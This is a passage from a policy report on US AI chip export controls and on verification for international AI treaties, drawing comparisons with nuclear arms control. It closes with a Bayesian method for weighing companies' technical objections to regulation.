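The cap for a middle-tier country was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A buyer could get up to about 1,700 H100s a year without counting against the cap. An American cloud company that met security conditions could also build data centers in the middle tier outside the cap, as long as it put no more than 7% of its AI computing power in any one of those countries and kept at least half in the United States. A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington. The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

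Critics mainly predicted that buyers in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers, that allies would resent their ranking, and that the system would be too complicated to run. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, predicted that the rule would hand most of the global chip market to Chinese companies. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned that middle-tier countries would look elsewhere because they couldn't count on American supply. Both companies sell cloud computing abroad and had a lot to lose. Accepting the prediction about administration requires less trust in the critics' motives, since BIS would have had to keep running totals for about 120 countries with a dozen or so officers abroad.

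Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Two days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The caps never limited anyone, so the withdrawal doesn't show whether buyers would have turned to China or whether BIS could have kept count. It does support the forecast about allies, because partner governments protested alongside industry, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports. But a new president who disliked his predecessor's rules might have dropped this one even without protests.

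Later events also gave some support to the fear behind the rule, that chips would leak through third countries. The Super Micro case, if proved, is an example. In November 2026 the Trump administration itself imposed licence requirements on advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. These requirements are much narrower than a worldwide system of caps, but they return to the idea that exports to a friendly country can need a licence because of what may happen to the chips after the sale.

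The withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule cast doubt on an older licence requirement, which few people outside the field would have predicted. Since November 2023, exporters had needed a licence to sell advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The AI Diffusion Rule moved this requirement to a different section of the regulations. When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too, as Holland & Knight (2026) explain. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed on 31 May that it still applied, more than a year after BIS announced the withdrawal. BIS did not formally rescind the rule until November 2026.

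### Computing that never crosses a border

Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad because BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley Rein. The customer receives only the results of the computation, not a controlled product. That reading was reasonable when most rented computing was ordinary office software, but it left a large gap once rented machines could train frontier models. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, reports that Megaspeed, a data center company with an office in Singapore, is suspected of selling this kind of remote access to Chinese companies.

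In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power over remote access. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) explains the gap the bill was meant to fill. The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 instead requires a licence to export or transfer the chips themselves if the seller knows that they will go into a data center providing "significant" computing power to companies with a Chinese parent. The rule doesn't treat renting as an export. It ties the duty to a physical product, over which BIS's authority is well established.

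"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model on chips that do arithmetic as fast as the H100. On 760 of them, the same run would take about five months. The threshold applies to all of a data center's Chinese-owned customers together, and linked data centers count as one, so the threshold is harder to avoid by splitting an order. But a company could still rent several hundred chips from each of a few unconnected operators, and it is unclear whether the rule covers chips that have never left the United States.

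Enforcement will depend on finding out who ultimately owns a customer. A data centre operator has to trace ownership through shell companies, as a bank does when it checks for money laundering. It also has to keep checking its customers after it buys the chips, because it may acquire Chinese customers later. Operators already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

Morrison Foerster's lawyers say that some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable. Companies may find it hard to contest them in court, because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review. *Loper Bright* therefore helps companies less here than it would against other agencies. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, so the bureau may lack the drafters' knowledge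 of the text it has to enforce. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

### The chip bills in December 2026

Congress is considering adding three chip bills to the annual defence bill: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment. Cooper and Burke (2026) record in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their own versions of the defence bill by October.

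Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Both chambers still have to pass the final text, and President Trump has to sign it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace in *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that there was as much as a 65% chance of at least a couple of the measures passing.

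The Overwatch Act would partly reverse the administration's recent loosening of chip export rules. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some chip exports to China from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. One condition caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that American customers receive. If American customers received a million of a given chip, BIS could license up to 500,000 for China and Macau, more than three times CNAS's middle estimate of all the AI chips smuggled in 2024. Someone who knows only about smuggling could therefore badly misjudge how many chips China can get.

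### Whether leaky controls still slow a rival

Defenders of the controls mostly accept that chips get through. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, told Congress that smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of chips into China, but that the controls had hampered China's access to advanced hardware. Both claims can be true, because smugglers have to pay intermediaries and charge for the risk of arrest, and their buyers get no warranty or technical support. If smuggled chips cost 50% more, the same budget buys a third fewer.

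As a hypothetical example, if export controls left a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power, and the computing power used at the frontier doubled every six months, the rival would be about 20 months behind (log₂ 10 is 3.3 doublings). Smuggling that doubled the rival's supply would shorten the gap by six months, to about 14. This calculation treats computing power as equivalent to ability, but a rival that used better algorithms or distillation could be much closer.

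There is some direct evidence that the chip controls have had an effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. He had no obvious reason to flatter American policy. Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when the controls began, defended them in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* (June 2026). He compared access to the best chips to having better radar, and noted that the first Trump administration had been moving in the same direction. Estevez was defending his own record, but he knew the classified reasons for the policy better than most of its critics.

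CSIS argues that the controls can delay Chinese AI development without decisively blocking it, and points to DeepSeek, which built competitive models using chips bought before the bans, sanctioned imports and smuggled hardware. This objection applies only to claims that the controls would block China's progress. CSIS's more serious worry is long-term harm. Beijing has used the controls to justify heavy investment in Chinese chip companies, and foreign buyers may come to prefer suppliers that aren't subject to US rules. But China was already pursuing self-sufficiency in chips before 2022, so only part of that investment can be a response to the controls. The European and Israeli companies that CSIS thinks might win customers do not yet sell a comparable product in large numbers.

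Former licensing officials know a good deal about how chips get around export controls and what it would cost to catch more of them. They have no special insight into how far a given shortage sets back a Chinese laboratory, which depends on how well its researchers use the chips they have. A one-year delay is worth much more if the US government has a plan for that year, such as securing model weights or negotiating with Beijing, than if it only postpones the same competition.

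## Diplomatic and arms-control experience and proposals for international AI agreements

A government can impose export controls on its own, but a treaty needs the consent of the states it restrains. People who have negotiated or enforced arms treaties therefore ask questions about an AI proposal that engineers tend to leave out, such as why a rival would sign it, how each side would catch the other cheating, and what the honest side could then do.

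### What treaty practitioners look for

The arms treaties that practitioners consider sound mostly share six elements. The examples below come from New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons from 2011 until it expired in February 2026, and from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check whether those states keep that promise.

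| Element | Nuclear example | Question for an AI treaty |
|---|---|---|
| A defined controlled item | Long-range missiles, bombers and their warheads | Does it restrict chips, training runs, models or research? |
| A declared baseline | Lists of missiles and bases, updated twice a year | How many chips does each state have, and where? |
| Inspection rights | Up to 18 visits a year | Who may enter a data center, and at what notice? |
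| A body to judge disputes | A joint commission; the IAEA's board | Can the accused state block a finding? |
| A response to breach | Referral to the UN Security Council; withdrawal | What can others do before a forbidden model is finished? |
| A reason to join | Limits on a rival's weapons; civilian nuclear technology | What does a state with no leading AI company gain? |

People subject to inspections also influence them. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) draws on the account of Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START. She prioritized effective verification, but the American military had complained that earlier inspections cost too much and interrupted its work, so the negotiators reduced the many types of inspection to two. They also required both sides to share data from missile test flights because some senators insisted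 on it, although Gottemoeller thought verification no longer needed it. An AI treaty would also have to satisfy companies, since they own most of the large data centers.

### What counts as adequate verification

No inspection system catches every violation, so arms-control practitioners ask whether a system is adequate, meaning that it would catch a significant violation in time for the other parties to respond. Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviet Union over medium-range missiles, described much the same test to senators in 1988, when they were considering the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

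The IAEA quantifies both parts of the test. It treats 8 kg of plutonium as significant because it estimates that one weapon requires that much, though Baker notes that critics consider the figure too high. It typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. AI has no agreed equivalent of the 8 kg threshold. AI inspections would also have to be frequent, because a training run may take only weeks or months and the developer can copy the finished weights within hours.

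Inspectors can't look everywhere, so they often choose sites at random, as Shavit proposed doing with chips. If a treaty covers thousands of declared sites and 1% of them are in breach, 100 random inspections have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one violation, and about 298 inspections have a 95% chance. The IAEA accepts a similar risk, since it aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

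The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every violation they see. If they recognised only half, 100 inspections would have a 39% chance of detecting one. Even if they recognised every violation, an agency that carried out 100 inspections a year would take about three years to reach a 95% chance, long after a forbidden training run had ended. Random sampling also helps much less when there are few sites. If one of 100 data centers is in breach, inspectors have to visit 95 of them for a 95% chance of finding it, so they might as well station someone permanently at each.

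As with Shavit's chips, inspectors can sample only the sites they know about. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges this limit in its proposal to put verification devices in particular data centers. Those devices could show that almost all the work at one site followed the rules, but they would provide no information about sites without them.

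### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023, Sam Altman and two other OpenAI leaders wrote that the world would eventually need something like an IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than human experts. The agency they proposed would inspect projects above a threshold of ability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers deploy their models.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has limited power. It checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons, but national regulators license reactors, and its safety standards are mostly advisory. It was founded in 1957, more than a decade before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it most of its inspection work. An AI agency without a treaty behind it would have little to enforce.

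*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* stays closer to the nuclear regime. It proposes that an international agency check national regulators, and that states whose regulators fail be denied advanced chips. This gives states a reason to join, as long as they can't buy comparable chips elsewhere.

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, reports that people have often dismissed the idea of applying IAEA-style verification to AI as unworkable because of broad differences in technology, enforcement or the role of states. She instead examined 24 of the IAEA's tools one by one. A shared database of public information about AI rated highly for feasibility because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Voluntary reporting by developers rated in the middle. Full hardware inventories for data centers rated low because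 they require a central body with the power to demand them. However, the tools that need the least consent also verify the least. For example, a database of company announcements is unlikely to reveal a secret training run.

### The draft treaty and the verification designs

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote out a full draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Their draft would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Its main limits are:

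- a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold for "systemic risk";
- approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP;
- a ban on using more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further;
- a ban on keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000, outside monitored facilities.

These limits are mostly consistent. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed would need about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small unmonitored cluster is too slow for a banned run. But the same cluster would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so its owner could secretly carry out some runs that require approval.

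Scher and colleagues specify more of the six elements than most proposals do. States would declare their chips, intelligence agencies would look for undeclared ones, and a technical body would run inspections. Countries outside the treaty would lose access to AI chips. A country that broke the rules would face sanctions, and then unspecified measures to disrupt its project.

From a practitioner's point of view, the draft's weakest part is its decision-making body. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, approves "challenge inspections" of suspect sites and decides by consensus, which appears to let either country block an inspection of its own data center. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The draft partly makes up for this by supporting independent American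 and Chinese efforts to check on each other. The consensus rule is also realistic, since neither country is likely to let others outvote it. Even strong inspection rights may go unused, since no state has ever requested a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty.

Other researchers have worked on verification without proposing a particular treaty. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) groups ten methods by the access they require. A state can use satellites, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers without the other side's permission. It needs permission to inspect data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The last two methods, tracking chips and having them report on their own use, need rules about the hardware. The grouping helps negotiators see which methods a state can use today and which it would have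 to bargain for.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues asked which kinds of agreement states could verify. They deliberately assumed that developers could spread training over many small data centers, that algorithms would improve fast, and that treaties might have to cover secret military uses. On those assumptions, states can already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. They can't yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could do so after about five years of serious work. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain very hard to verify even then.

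In one of the report's designs, each data center would contain simple verification hardware that gathers evidence of what the chips are doing. A separate data center, which both sides had checked, would test that evidence confidentially, so each side could learn whether the other had followed the rules without seeing its models. Nobody has yet built this system. The report's 27 contributors include two arms-control researchers, Yanliang Pan of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, but the contributors don't all endorse every claim in it.

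Baker later led a more detailed study, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which describes six layers of verification. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to them, and three depend on people, such as whistleblowers. If each layer missed half of all violations and they failed independently, only 1.6% of violations would escape all six. But layers can fail together. If a state hid a data center completely, the three hardware layers would not detect it, and the chance of missing it would rise to 12.5%. According to the study, states need significant progress on a list of research problems before they can verify compliance with confidence.

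### How well nuclear verification has worked

Baker's 2023 study is the most useful source on the nuclear comparison because it looks at failures as well as successes. Baker, then at Stanford University, had studied arms treaties but not negotiated them. The study covers the NPT, the American-Russian treaties and the bans on nuclear tests.

No state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the NPT as a non-nuclear state, although seven are known to have tried. North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. No state is known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under full IAEA safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities that the IAEA's standard inspections missed.

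The negotiators who designed those inspections in the early 1970s concentrated on declared sites. According to Baker, they thought that intelligence agencies would find and report secret ones, that most states couldn't build a complete nuclear programme alone, and that governments would never accept inspectors with far-reaching access. Iraq then came close to building a bomb, partly in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited, and this became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places, often with 24 hours' notice. Each state has to accept it separately, and few have tested it by trying to cheat.

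Baker concludes that the problems facing a treaty on large-scale AI training would each be similar to, or less severe than, one that a nuclear treaty has overcome, if researchers first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and governments start with a limited system that they can expand. This is encouraging, but an AI treaty would have to overcome all of the problems at once, which is harder than overcoming each in a different treaty. The first condition is also a large one, since researchers are still developing these inspection methods.

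### Whether chips resemble fissile material

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on plutonium and highly enriched uranium because nobody can make a nuclear weapon without one or the other. Supporters of compute governance make a similar argument about advanced chips, which leading developers can't do without.

Ian Stewart, who had worked on nonproliferation for Britain's Ministry of Defence, argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in June 2023 that the IAEA might not be the best model for AI. Its inspectors mainly account for nuclear material, and the comparison between that material and chips fails in several ways. A radiation detector can identify plutonium, but inspectors can't tell by looking at a chip whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little, whereas Scher and colleagues estimate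 that the computation needed to reach a given AI ability falls by two-thirds each year. A state can hand over plutonium after a violation, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a model.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a related objection. Nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards, and there is no comparable way to detect that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers who try to explain what happens inside models can't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. This objection is strong against a treaty that limits what models can do, but weaker against one that limits chips or training compute, because inspectors can count chips without understanding the models.

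One advantage of controlling chips is that a hidden store of them loses value as newer ones appear, while plutonium stays usable for decades. Chips are therefore a reasonable thing for a treaty to control, but the limits would need regular revision as algorithms improve.

### How much access inspectors need

The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the early 1970s because it feared espionage. By 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev was willing to accept very intrusive ones. The United States had proposed inspecting almost any suspect site, but it withdrew the idea because its own military, intelligence agencies and contractors didn't want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. Governments that demand access to a rival's sites often don't consider whether they would grant the same access at home.

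AI companies have similar reasons to worry, because a stolen model or training method could be worth billions of dollars. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuing physical access to chips, at least at first. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could make agreements credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. The two positions largely apply to different periods, since the treaty needs people on site because the tools aren't ready yet.

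Nuclear inspectors can check a fact without seeing more than they need to. For example, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while soft covers hid their design. The host country also escorts inspectors and may examine their equipment. Baker quotes a report in which the IAEA said it knew of no substantiated leak of safeguards information. The agency was assessing itself, but the record is still reassuring because governments would have had good reason to complain about a leak. However, counting warheads is much simpler than checking a computation, and data center inspections need a digital way to hide sensitive information while inspectors do their checks.

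Inspections also have to seem fair. Countries without nuclear weapons worried that the NPT's inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear powers helped ease this worry by offering to open their own commercial plants to inspectors. If the United States wanted other countries to admit inspectors to their data centers, it would probably have to admit them to its own.

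### Negotiating while the technology changes

Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union needed nine years of intermittent talks to conclude START, which cut their long-range nuclear weapons. New START took only about a year, but its negotiators could reuse definitions and inspection methods from START, whereas an AI treaty has no predecessor. Even after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program, the IAEA's members took six years to agree on the text of the Additional Protocol.

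If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds every year, it would fall about 20,000-fold in nine years, and a limit written at the start of the talks would be useless by the end. To keep the same level of protection, the draft's limit of 16 chips would have to fall to less than one chip in under three years. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to restrict research on algorithms, though such restrictions would be much harder to verify than limits on chips and would provoke more opposition.

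Treaties can deal with some of this by leaving technical details to a body that can revise them. The draft lets parties change its thresholds later, and the NPT left the details of inspections to separate agreements with the IAEA. Governments can also build the verification hardware while diplomats talk, though someone has to pay for that work before there is a treaty. The five years that Harack and colleagues estimate can then overlap with the negotiations.

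### Political will or technique

Scher and colleagues believe their treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but admit that the political will doesn't exist. In an earlier report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal technical solutions weren't feasible yet, but that physical inspections could often replace them. On this view, a government that badly wanted a treaty could make up for missing technology by accepting more intrusive inspections.

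Harack and colleagues put more weight on technique, arguing that better verification makes new agreements politically possible. They say that new ways of verifying missiles helped bring about the INF Treaty. The treaty is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because according to Baker, inspectors under it and its successors mainly counted missiles and measured their length, which they could have done in 1972. The bigger change was that the Soviet leadership had become willing to let them in.

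The United States withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 because President Trump thought the terms were bad, even though IAEA inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits. Verification wasn't the obstacle here either, because a government can have good evidence that its rival is complying and still not want the agreement.

AI differs from the missile case because even willing governments today have no equivalent of a tape measure for verifying a rule about computations. Lack of political will is the main obstacle to starting talks, but the available verification techniques would limit what the talks could agree on. Baker's advice to build an incomplete verification system early makes sense for both reasons, because engineers could test the system and a government that suddenly wanted a treaty could expand it.

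### When practitioners were wrong

Experienced people have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic about verification. The early IAEA negotiators thought states wouldn't accept inspectors with wide access, but dozens of states did after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered in 1991. In 1990, Jon Jennekens, who ran the IAEA's inspections, had called Iraq's cooperation exemplary. He knew the declared sites well, but he could learn little about the rest of the country from Iraq's cooperation there.

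By contrast, Senator Richard Lugar's doubts about verifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty proved too broad. Lugar, who had helped create the American programme to dismantle Soviet weapons, opposed the treaty in 1999, partly because he doubted that its verification would be effective. The treaty has still not come into force, but its organisation has built most of the planned monitoring network, which has detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, including a first one that was much smaller than the Hiroshima bomb. The network could still miss very small or well-muffled explosions.

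The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after signing it. In 2001 Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, rejected a plan to add inspections, saying they wouldn't catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. His judgment remains untested. Biology is in some respects a closer match for AI than missiles are, because the same equipment has many peaceful uses and small sites matter. If Mahley was right, his argument is a problem for verifying AI research in small laboratories, but less so for rules on huge data centers.

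These few cases suggest that practitioners are better at describing what governments will accept now than at predicting what they will accept after a shock. A negotiator who says China would never admit foreign inspectors to its data centers may be right today but wrong a year after an AI disaster. Negotiators' warnings that inspectors will miss undeclared sites have a much better record.

### The Paris Call

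On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The list doesn't include the United States, China, Google or Meta. Two weeks later, President Macron counted 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

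Measured against the six elements, the Paris Call is mostly a statement of intentions:

- **Controlled item:** It covers "frontier models" but doesn't define them.
- **Baseline:** Developers promise to disclose their models' abilities, limits and known risks, but nobody has to declare chips or training runs.
- **Inspection:** Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so they keep a lot of discretion.
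- **Disputes:** It names no body to settle them. The signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".
- **Breach:** It sets no penalty.
- **Reason to join:** The text offers little beyond cooperation, though Macron has argued that companies should have to accept its principles to get access to markets.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the Call lacks teeth. The criticism is accurate. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control expert, similarly called a 2002 American-Russian treaty with no verification of its own "domestic political theater". The Call does promise strict compliance with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the US government hasn't signed.

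Weak declarations have sometimes led to stronger agreements. In 1975, 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act, which asked them to give notice of large military exercises. In 1986, the Stockholm agreement made notice compulsory and let foreign inspectors check compliance, including on Soviet territory. The Paris Call's promises to publish evaluation results in a standard format and classify incidents consistently are its parts most likely to develop this way, because inspectors would later need both. But neither China nor the United States is among the Paris Call's signatories, whereas the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act at the start.

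### The UN Secretary-General's one-year call

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework to manage AI risks. allAfrica quotes him asking states to "begin discussions". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged them to develop the framework within a year, which is plenty of time to begin discussions but very little to finish a treaty.

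The UN chief's list includes shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency and independent oversight of advanced models. The next day he asked the Security Council for common methods to "evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Verifying risks is different from verifying that states comply with a treaty. CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI* summarises a brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board that similarly defines AI verification as independently confirming how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its developer tested it properly. Negotiators would have to turn this into specific duties before inspectors could find anyone in breach.

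The call doesn't yet provide any of the six elements, though it includes a request for oversight and some reasons smaller states might join. Guterres wants to help every country put the safeguards into practice and has proposed a fund to build their AI skills. Interest is growing. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN's high-level week in 2026, up from three in 2017. But mentioning AI in a speech doesn't commit a leader to admitting inspectors. Guterres also can't bind states, and he leaves office at the end of December, so someone else will have to keep up the pressure.

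Whether states could reach an agreement within a year depends on what it would require of them. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, states took only five months to adopt a convention requiring early notice of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. This was quick partly because the convention required them to share information rather than accept limits, and needed no inspectors. The UN climate convention took about 15 months and left binding targets for later. Guterres also wants countries to be more open about serious AI incidents and near misses, and an agreement on that could realistically be ready by November 2027. An agreement to limit training would require the United States and China to want it, and would also require five years of work on verification, which has barely begun.

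## How to weigh technical objections from AI and chip companies

Verifying a limit on AI training would take new hardware, and only a few companies could build it. Negotiators would have to ask those companies what is possible, as legislators already do when they write chip rules. The companies are often the right ones to ask, because Nvidia's engineers know things about Nvidia's chips that outsiders can't find out, and frontier developers have unpublished test results. But the companies also tend to gain if lawmakers believe a rule can't work.

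A factual claim is interested testimony if the person making it gains when others believe it. The person may still be sincere. An engineer may think a duty is infeasible because nobody has given her the time and money to find a way to meet it, and her employer can then send her to the hearing instead of a more optimistic colleague. A bill's sponsor and a campaign group that has raised money to promote the bill also give interested testimony when they say it will work.

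### Choosing between experts who disagree

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can choose between two experts when the novice can't judge the subject directly. He listed five sources of evidence:

1. the arguments each expert gives, including replies to the other;
2. whether further experts agree;
3. what people who can judge expertise think of each expert, including the credentials they have awarded;
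4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. the experts' track records.

A legislator who can't follow a technical argument can still notice when one side answers the other's points and the other side changes the subject. Goldman thought this was some evidence of who is right. This evidence is weaker when one side can afford professional advocates, since their replies may be smooth only because they are practiced at debate.

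Agreement among experts is also easy to overrate. Goldman pointed out that if a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed whether or not the guru was right. A trade association's letter is often similar. If ten companies sign a text that one lawyer drafted, the reader still has only one argument to consider. The same goes for ten campaign groups that rely on a single think tank's estimate.

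Credentials rarely help settle disputes over AI rules, because both sides can find qualified experts. Knowing each side's interests would help more if only one side had a stake in the outcome, but usually both do.

Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best evidence, because time can turn a claim that only experts can assess into one that anybody can check. For example, anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens, even though few people can calculate its date. Technical objections to laws are harder to check this way, because if a legislature drops a duty because companies called it unworkable, nobody finds out whether they were right. The companies' track records therefore leave out their most successful objections.

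### Why a predictable objection says little

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how much an objection should count. Suppose a legislator thinks a proposed rule has a 30% chance of being infeasible. The company that would have to follow it objects to 95% of infeasible rules, but also to 80% of feasible ones, because complying costs money either way.

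Out of 1,000 such rules, 300 are infeasible, and the company objects to 285 of them. It also objects to 560 of the 700 feasible rules. Of its 845 objections, 285, or about 34%, are to infeasible rules. After hearing an objection, the legislator should raise the estimated probability that the rule is infeasible from 30% to 34%.

Now suppose the company concedes that the rule is feasible. It concedes this for 15 of the infeasible rules and 140 of the feasible ones, so 15 of its 155 concessions, or about 10%, are wrong. The concession therefore lowers the legislator's estimate of the chance that the rule is infeasible from 30% to about 10%. The company's statements are much more informative when they go against its interests.

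A company's objection still slightly raises the probability that a rule is infeasible. Its opposition is therefore not evidence that the rule is workable, though people who distrust the industry sometimes treat it that way. A good independent reason to think the rule is infeasible remains just as good after the company repeats it.

All these percentages are invented, and the result depends mostly on the 80%. If the company objected to only 30% of feasible rules, its objection would raise the figure to 58%. A legislator can roughly estimate the real rate from how often the company objected to earlier rules that turned out to be workable. If a company objects to every rule, its objections give almost no evidence about which rules are unworkable, even when they are correct.

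Several objections are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. If five companies each objected at the original rates, without coordinating, together they would raise the probability that the rule is infeasible to about 50%. A single objection from an engineer with nothing at stake would raise it to 77% if she called 80% of infeasible rules infeasible but only 10% of feasible ones.

### What carries more weight

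The concession in the example is an admission against interest. American courts allow some statements of this kind as an exception to the rule against hearsay, on the theory that people seldom say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. In policy, it is hard to work out what the speaker's interest is. A large developer that calls a safety duty affordable may be honest, or it may favor the duty because its smaller rivals can't afford it.

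An objection is also more credible when it includes details that others can check, because the speaker could be caught making a false claim. Trade associations opposing the Chip Security Act, the American bill on locating exported AI chips, argued that many data centers are "air-gapped", or cut off from outside networks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, reports this objection and replies that exporters could use on-site audits or certifications for such places. The objection was a good one because a chip with no connection can't answer a message from a server, so a law requiring every chip to answer would be infeasible for those sites. It also gave the drafters a specific problem to fix, which a general complaint about feasibility would not have done, and the audits are a sensible solution.

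Readers can also compare what a company tells legislators with what it tells customers and investors. Its product manuals have to be accurate enough for customers to use, and American securities law punishes material misstatements to investors. If a company advertises a function to customers but calls it unproven in a hearing, the advertisement is usually the better guide to what its engineers can do, though it may exaggerate how well the function works.

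Finally, a company's rivals and employees sometimes disagree with it in public, and the employees risk their jobs by doing so. Rivals often have their own motives, but if one of them already sells what the company says is impossible, that settles much of the argument. In 1974 the American plastics industry faced a strict new limit on workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas that causes liver cancer. Its representatives said plants couldn't meet the limit, and a study done for the industry warned of about two million lost jobs. Within a couple of years most plants had complied and the industry was still growing. One producer, B.F. Goodrich, had developed a process for removing the gas and licensed it to competitors.

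### Nvidia and the trade association on chip tracking

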